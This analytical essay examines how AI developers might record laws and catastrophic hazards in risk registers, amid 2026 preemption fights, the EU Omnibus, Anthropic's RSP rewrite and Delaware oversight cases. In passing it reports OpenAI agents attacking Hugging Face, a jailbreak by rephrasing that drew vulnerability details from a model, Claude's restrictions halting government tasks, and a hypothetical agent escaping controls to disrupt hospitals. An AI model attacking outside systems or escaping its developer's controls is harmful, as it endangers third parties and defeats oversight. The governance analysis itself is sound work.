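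None of these measures is a statute, and Baker Botts advises companies that state laws remain enforceable until courts rule otherwise. A developer that lowered its compliance score when Trump signed the December order would have done so three weeks before SB 53 took effect.

Colorado weakened its AI law in May 2026, when it replaced its AI Act with rules based mainly on giving notice. No court had yet ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the US Justice Department. EPIC complained that the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". But the original act was about discrimination by AI systems in high-risk uses, so a frontier developer should not change its estimate of a biological or cyber catastrophe because of the change.

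The main arguments for preemption are about costs, and they also do not address the size of the danger. CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, though the figure depends on the group's assumptions about how fast companies adopt AI. Its president, Matt Schruers, argued at a panel on 1 December that inconsistent state rules are especially costly for small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He could be right about the costs even if the danger is very large.

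A federal law could also both simplify a company's duties and tighten the controls on its competitors, depending on whether Congress sets a ceiling or a floor for state rules. If Congress required developers to report incidents within 15 days, New York could still require reports within 72 hours under a floor but not under a ceiling.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described the June draft of the leading House bill, by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. They introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would stop states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, told the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI" and objected that states could not respond to new risks during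 the ban.

On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would leave stricter state laws in force. Three days later the National Governors Association called for a national framework in which the federal government handles national and international risks and states keep room to protect consumers, workers and children, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. If this division became law, the federal government would be responsible for most of the catastrophic risks that SB 53 and the RAISE Act now address. Whether frontier developers then faced weaker or stronger controls would depend on what Congress put in place of those two laws.

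### A delay in Europe

In the summer of 2026 the EU relaxed one part of its AI Act and, within a week, began to enforce another. An amending law, the Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that help employers choose whom to hire, to December 2027 and August 2028. The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models still took effect on 2 August, and the Commission used them that month.

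A developer whose risk register had a single entry called "EU AI Act" might have lowered that entry's score in July, just as its exposure rose. With separate entries for the two sets of duties, it would have seen that the delay mainly helped other companies, including some of its customers.

Even for high-risk systems, a later deadline is weak evidence that the danger was overstated. Legislators may postpone a duty because companies and regulators aren't ready for it. The systems are then as likely to cause harm as before, with less supervision until the new deadline. The Omnibus also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026, so it was not purely deregulatory.

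### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic used to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied it would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, no longer contains that pledge. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the company kept its existing safeguards but turned some future ones into recommendations for the whole industry, including security strong enough to stop foreign governments from stealing model weights.

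Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change: its tests often couldn't show whether a model's risk was high or low, the safeguards for more capable models would be very hard for one company to achieve alone, and there was "an anti-regulatory political climate". When Anthropic wrote the first version in 2023, it hoped that governments would see the danger and help coordinate a response by the time models became much more capable. By 2026 it thought policymakers had turned towards competitiveness and growth instead.

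The climate seems to have been background to the rewrite rather than its trigger. Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite and had pushed for it for about a year. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) says it was mainly a response to design flaws, and that the poor prospects for regulation were "not a very recent update" for him. He expected that Anthropic might need protection against state-backed attackers within two years, and saw no plausible way to build it in time without pausing or something close to it. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would set off very burdensome duties.

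These flaws would have existed under any government, but would have mattered less if a law had bound every developer. Anthropic mainly argues that if one company paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" (quoted in Futurism). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation.

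So Anthropic was responding to weak controls on the industry. Its legal exposure had hardly changed, because no law had required the pledge, and it did not claim that the danger was overstated. When a company can rely less on outside controls, it normally has more reason to strengthen its own, but Anthropic loosened its pledge. This makes sense only if the world is safer with Anthropic among the leading developers than behind them. That may be true, but Anthropic has a strong interest in believing it, because it earns billions of dollars from staying in front.

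Critics worry about what Anthropic will do without its safety pledge. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* quotes Chris Painter, a director of the evaluation organisation METR, who liked the new emphasis on public risk reports but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the company rationalises one small step after another. Williams and Freund think Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They say a real pause would have been a credible warning to everyone else, and that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They also argue that if, as Anthropic says, only regulation can solve the problem, the company should campaign harder for it.

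Williams and Freund nevertheless became more positive as they studied the policy. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and a footnote in the old version already let the company lower its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones. They think openly dropping a promise is better than keeping one that nobody will follow. Karnofsky makes a related argument that staff may follow rigid rules to the letter while neglecting more useful safety work.

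Anthropic still makes some conditional promises under its new policy. It will delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its competitors with such models can make that argument and it has not matched them. If it goes ahead in a dangerous situation partly because others would do so anyway, its board and an independent trust must approve the decision, and it must report what it has done to encourage regulation. Version 3.1 of the policy states more clearly that Anthropic is free to pause whenever it thinks it should.

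New laws affect Anthropic indirectly through its promise to match competitors. A law requiring every other leading developer to prove its models safe could produce the evidence that triggers the promise, and Anthropic would then have to match those developers or delay. A company with such a policy should review it whenever a government strengthens or weakens the rules for its competitors.

### Excluded over a safeguard

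Anthropic came under pressure from the US government even though the country had few AI safety statutes. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and on 3 March the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply-chain risk. Engadget linked Anthropic's new scaling policy to this pressure, but Karnofsky had worked on the policy for a year, which suggests that the dispute was not the main cause.

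Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In August a district court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, Nolan reports. In September a federal appeals court upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the statute in the California case requires a hostile motive, which Anthropic did not have. The appeals court held that the other statute requires no such motive, so it was enough that Claude might refuse to work when the military needed it.

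In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority wrote that Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped tasks for government users more than once. It also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company supported more AI regulation. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

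A safeguard normally reduces the risk that a company will break a rule, but in this case it exposed Anthropic to government action. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a court filing in which seventeen former officials warned that such action could discourage developers from adopting safeguards. They argued that no company can promise to develop its products safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes" leads to such a designation.

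The exclusion also affects companies that never negotiated with the Pentagon. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that federal contractors who rely on Anthropic's models now face legal risk and possible disruption. These contractors might add Claude's restrictions to their own registers as a threat to their contracts, even if they agree with the reasons for the restrictions.

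### An export order in June

On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) cites media reports that researchers at Amazon, a major Anthropic investor, had found they could get information about software vulnerabilities from Fable by rephrasing a question. They reportedly took the finding to the White House.

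The order was at least partly about danger, so other developers could learn more from it than from the Pentagon's designation. But experts disputed how serious the flaw was. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said competing models could find the same ones without any trick. Dozens of security executives signed a letter describing the capability as normal in a model that writes secure code. Some analysts also doubted Amazon's motives because it sells competing models. A developer that wanted to know whether its own models were dangerous would have learned more by repeating Amazon's test than by treating the order as a warning.

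The two actions suggest that deregulation may not reduce legal exposure. Trump's administration opposed new AI safety laws, yet it used existing powers over procurement and exports against a leading developer. A company can read a statute and plan for it, but Chris Wysopal, a security expert who signed the letter, complained that there was "nothing open and public" about how officials had judged the models. A developer that deleted the regulatory entries from its risk register because Congress had passed no law would have missed both actions. Anthropic itself does now warn investors about political backlash.

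### Calls for binding rules

OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation on 9 September, two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). The company may have wanted rules that would also slow its competitors, or a single federal law to replace state laws. The wish to replace state laws probably does not fully explain the request, since OpenAI had asked California to toughen SB 53 a month earlier. Other developers can learn much more about the danger from the attack than from OpenAI's request for a law.

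Trump chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September, he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes it as self-policing, and nobody can enforce it in court. Anthropic signed four days after the appeals court upheld its exclusion from military work. Meta signed although it had refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice.

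A developer could list the accord as a control on its competitors, but should give it less weight than a statute because a company can abandon the accord when keeping it becomes expensive. Anthropic cited this problem when it dropped its own pledge. The accord would be more useful if the outside auditors' findings reached other developers or the public.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November's midterm elections, for the term that begins in January 2027. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. A new bipartisan House caucus on AI safety plans to assess the causes of serious incidents. Trahan's revised bill would expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors, and she may proceed without Obernolte.

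These plans may still fail. Democrats hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto by Trump. If the bill failed for that reason, developers would learn about the balance of power in Washington, but their estimates of catastrophic risk should barely change.

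## How can a company record a law as both a duty and a warning?

Directors of an AI company may need to know how dangerous its models are even if the company obeys every AI law. Courts in Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, have let shareholders sue directors who allegedly relied on compliance with safety rules and didn't monitor safety itself. A risk register with separate but linked entries for a law and for the danger it addresses would inform the board about both compliance and safety. The company would also be less likely to drop a safeguard by accident when the law changes.

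### Ice cream and airliners

Shareholders of a Delaware company can sue its directors, on the company's behalf, for failing to oversee it. Lawyers call this a Caremark claim, after a 1996 case. Most of these claims fail because the shareholders must show that the directors acted in bad faith, either by making no real attempt to set up a system for reporting the company's central risks to them, or by having a system and consciously ignoring its warnings.

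In early 2015 an outbreak of listeria, a bacterium, forced the ice cream maker Blue Bell to recall all its products, stop production at every plant and lay off more than a third of its staff. Three people died, according to Foley's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*. A shareholder sued the directors, who argued that the board didn't need to monitor food safety because federal and state governments already regulated Blue Bell heavily and regularly inspected its plants, as Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) explains.

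In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a case against Blue Bell's directors continue. It rejected the argument that the company's compliance with food regulations showed board oversight, because a company can nominally comply while its board has no system for monitoring food safety. Managers had received test reports of listeria in some plants, but board minutes showed "no board-level discussion" of them (quoted in Skadden, 2019). Directors have wide discretion over how to design a monitoring system, but they must at least try to have one.

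The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) concerned the 737 MAX. Shareholders alleged that Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not discuss the subject regularly. The court refused to dismiss the claim against the directors, although the regulator had approved the plane. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing* (2021) places the ruling in a series of similar ones that followed product safety disasters. JD Supra reports that the case settled for $237.5 million, so no court decided whether the directors had broken their duty.

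### What the rulings mean for AI developers

Model safety is probably as central to a frontier developer as food safety is to a company that sells only ice cream. If the developer's board heard every quarter that the company filed its SB 53 reports on time, but never heard what the safety tests found, it would be in much the same position as Blue Bell's board. The rulings therefore give directors a reason to ask for regular reports on the danger itself, including bad test results.

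They don't require much more than that. Both courts ruled at an early stage, when judges assume that the shareholders' factual claims are true. Jones Day doesn't consider *Marchand* a "sea change" in directors' duties. A board that sincerely tries to monitor safety but does it badly will usually escape liability, so Delaware law doesn't require any particular kind of risk register. The duty protects the company, not the public. The Boeing shareholders sued on Boeing's behalf over its losses from the crashes, and the families of the dead had to bring their own cases.

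It is less clear whether the duty covers a danger that no law addresses. Delaware judges are more willing to blame directors for ignoring breaches of the law than for misjudging a business risk. In 2009, the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim that Citigroup's directors should have monitored the bank's exposure to subprime mortgages. Directors of an AI company could argue that catastrophic risk is a business risk too. SB 53 weakens that argument because it requires the company to have a framework that addresses catastrophic risk and to follow that framework. If Congress preempted SB 53, the pressure on directors might fall just as competitors stopped testing their models.

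Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. They can hardly do this without estimating the harm to outsiders, which is a good reason to record that harm on its own scale. But only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over the balance, so a person injured by a model could not sue on those grounds. The Caremark duty also applies to these companies, and being public benefit corporations doesn't clearly make it stricter.

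### Two entries for one law

The design below shows how an invented developer with more than $500 million in revenue could record SB 53. It doesn't describe any company's practice.

The general counsel owns the compliance entry, which covers late reports, departures from the published safety framework and the penalties for both. The head of safety owns the hazard entry, which covers the risk that an AI agent in internal use gets around the company's controls and disrupts outside computer systems, such as those of a hospital.

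The developer scores the hazard twice, once for its own costs and once for deaths and injuries among outsiders, and never adds the two scores. Separate scales prevent the problem in the earlier scoring example, where a large enough fine outranked a catastrophe even after the company had put a price on the deaths.

The company links the compliance entry and the hazard entry to each other. A short note on the link records what the law suggests about the danger and which controls it imposes on competitors. For each safety control in the hazard entry, the company also records whether the reason is the hazard, the law or both.

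Both owners review their entries within 30 days of a government passing, amending, delaying or repealing the law, or a court blocking it. An owner may leave an entry unchanged but must write down why.

Finally, the developer adopts a rule that repeal alone never removes a safety control. If a control existed only because of a law that no longer applies, it stays until the head of safety has estimated the risk without it and a committee of senior executives has accepted that risk. The rule doesn't cover paperwork, so the developer can stop sending forms that an office no longer requires. A useless control may stay in place for a few extra months, but this is a small drawback. Without the rule, a useful control could disappear with the law, and the developer might discover its value only after an accident.

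### From enactment to preemption

The numbers in this example are invented. Before SB 53, the developer's only control against the hazard is a test environment with no internet access. The developer estimates a 1% chance per year of an incident that would seriously injure 200 people.

When SB 53 passes, the general counsel opens a compliance entry and records an expected cost of $100,000 a year, based on a 10% yearly chance of one maximum penalty of $1 million. The head of safety asks whether the legislators knew something about the risk that the company doesn't. The legislators relied largely on test results that developers had already published, so the law itself doesn't raise the company's estimate of the safety risk.

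But SB 53 lists a model's escape from its developer's control as one possible cause of catastrophe, and the safety team realises that it has no good test for this in models it uses only internally. It adds real-time monitoring of internal agents and records both the hazard and the law as reasons. It also adds a risk assessment every three months and an anonymous channel for staff concerns, and records the law as the only reason for these two. The team estimates that the three new controls together halve the chance of an incident.

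This example assumes that Congress clearly overrides all of SB 53 and puts nothing in its place. The FRONTIER Act might not go that far. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations", as quoted by Broadband Breakfast. Lawyers could dispute whether "new" covers a law already in force, and SB 53's whistleblower protections might fall outside the bill.

| Field | Before SB 53 | SB 53 in force | SB 53 preempted |
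|---|---|---|---|
| **Compliance entry** | | | |
| Expected penalty per year | None | $100,000 | None for new conduct |
| Key risk indicator | None | Reports filed late | None |
| **Hazard entry** | | | |
| Harm to outsiders in one incident | 200 serious injuries | 200 serious injuries | 200 serious injuries |
| Yearly chance, own models | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Expected serious injuries per year, own models | 2 | 1 | 1 |
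| Yearly chance, competitors' models | 3% | 2% | 3% |
| Safety controls | Isolated test environment | Isolated test environment, monitoring, quarterly assessment, anonymous channel | All four remain |
| Filings to California | None | Incident reports and summaries | None |

Once a federal law preempts California's, counsel can close most of the compliance entry, although California might still pursue earlier breaches if the federal law's wording allows it. Counsel should also check which other laws still apply. The FRONTIER Act would preserve generally applicable law, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on such statutes. A developer that dropped a safeguard but continued to advertise it could still be sued.

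In the hazard entry, the developer raises its estimate for competitors' models because some competitors will probably test less. It could respond by strengthening its defences against other companies' agents, or by asking competitors to keep exchanging incident reports voluntarily.

The head of safety then reviews the two controls whose only stated reason was the law. Suppose the quarterly assessments found two serious weaknesses last year, and that without the assessments the yearly chance of an incident would rise from 0.5% to 0.7%, adding an expected 0.4 serious injuries a year. The head of safety keeps the assessments and changes their stated reason to the hazard. Nobody has used the anonymous channel, which could mean that staff have no concerns or that they don't trust it. The head of safety keeps it for another year because it costs little, though someone else might reasonably recommend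 closing it.

Without the linked entry, a finance manager unaware of the two weaknesses might have cut the budget for the assessments as soon as the law lapsed.

The review could end differently under the outline Trahan published in November, because some or all of SB 53 might remain in force. Counsel would have to keep the penalty in the register until it was clear who decides whether a state law is stricter than the federal one.

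### Indicators for legal change

A developer could use four indicators to check whether the linked entries work.

| Indicator | How to count it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Controls justified only by statute | Safety controls whose only stated reason is a law, as a share of all safety controls | The share stays high for years |
| Response to incident notices | Days from a regulator's notice of an incident until the head of safety changes or confirms the hazard's rating | Long delays, or instant confirmation every time |
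| Joint reviews | Changes to linked laws that both owners reviewed within 30 days, as a share of all such changes | Counsel finishes on time and the safety team doesn't |
| Hazards that no law names | Hazards without a linked law, as a share of all hazards | The share is zero |

In the example, the first indicator is 50% while SB 53 is in force, because the law is the only reason for two of the four controls. The indicator shows the share of controls that the developer would have to justify after a repeal. A high share doesn't prove that the safety work is poor, since a law may have added useful controls.

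A developer that heard of the AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026 could have used the second indicator to count the days until it had checked its own agents. The fourth indicator can show whether a company has copied its list of hazards from statutes.

Published proposals measure the danger more directly. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), Campos, Papadatos and colleagues ask developers to set a risk tolerance, a level of risk they commit not to exceed. The developer then pairs each key risk indicator with a key control indicator, which measures how well a safeguard works. When the risk indicator reaches a set level, the control indicator must reach its own set level. In their fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, needs a certain level of security to keep the risk of major economic damage below 1% a year.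 If the developer can't achieve the required level, it must pause development.

This reasoning supports the rule about repeal. According to Campos and colleagues, any two of the risk tolerance, the capability threshold and the required level of control determine the third. Repealing SB 53 would not make a model less capable, and SB 53 never set a risk tolerance, so the developer would need the same level of control as before. The case would be harder if the law had set the tolerance, because the developer would then have to choose one itself and might choose a looser one. Campos and colleagues think regulators should eventually set tolerances, as the FAA does when it limits catastrophic aircraft failures to less than one per billion flight hours.

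The register they propose has fields for an owner, the inherent and residual risk of the company's riskiest model, both kinds of indicator and an action plan, but none for laws. They also recommend external risk indicators, such as growing use of language models in cybercrime. A change in competitors' legal duties would fit well among these.

The four indicators in the table can't replace those of Campos and colleagues, since a company could do well on all four and still have a dangerous model and weak safeguards. Outsiders would also find the four indicators hard to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* uses criteria from Campos and colleagues to grade published company documents, but a company would have no obligation to publish its stated reasons for each control.

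### Is the extra work worth it?

Linked entries take time to maintain, and the reviews would probably take the most. Broadband Breakfast reports that the trade group CCIA counted 131 AI bills enacted by states in 2025, or about five every two weeks. A safety team that reviewed its hazards after each one would have little time for other work. Most of these laws presumably have nothing to do with catastrophic risk, so only a law linked to a hazard should trigger a joint review. Counsel would first decide which laws to link, and the safety team could check the rest every few months for any that counsel had missed.

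A company can limit the number of entries by recording each law and each hazard once and linking them. A developer with three laws and four hazards would then need seven entries and at most twelve links. If it wrote a separate entry for every combination, it would need twelve entries and would have to update each hazard in three places.

Another objection is that two owners may each expect the other to act. Campos and colleagues want one senior manager to be responsible for each risk, and a chief risk officer who runs the process and challenges decisions but doesn't own any risks. In the SB 53 example, the chief risk officer would check that both reviews happened and take disagreements to the executives' committee. The head of safety would own any control that appears in both entries, so counsel alone could not remove it. This works only if the head of safety can delay a release. Otherwise,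 the executive who can should own the hazard, with the safety team as adviser.

Candid entries also create legal exposure, because victims' lawyers may obtain them through discovery. The Delaware cases show that missing records can be dangerous too. At Blue Bell, managers had the test reports, but the board had no record of discussing them. Section 220 of Delaware's corporate law lets shareholders demand certain company records, which since 2025 have mostly been formal ones such as minutes and board papers. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) stresses that boards should document their safety oversight in a form they can show these shareholders.

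This answers only part of the objection. Directors benefit from a record that they monitored the danger, but the company could lose far more than Boeing's $237.5 million if victims of a catastrophe used the same record against it. A developer can reduce this risk if each entry gives the evidence, the estimate and the company's response, and if lawyers keep their advice in a separate document. An entry that describes a grave danger but no response would be very damaging in court, though the main fault would be the company's failure to respond. Some lawyers will still advise the company to write less, and on purely financial grounds they may be right.

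Staff can also learn to satisfy the indicators. An engineer could write "reduces risk" beside every control, and the share of controls justified only by statute would fall to zero. The head of safety could confirm an old rating within an hour of each incident notice. Campos and colleagues warn that risk management can become "purely performative" without regular independent checks. An internal auditor could pick a few controls each year and ask the safety team to show, with test results, what would happen without them. The auditor could also count how often an incident notice changed a rating. If twenty notices in a row changed nothing, the company's safeguards may be excellent, but the auditor should read the explanation for each unchanged rating before accepting that conclusion.
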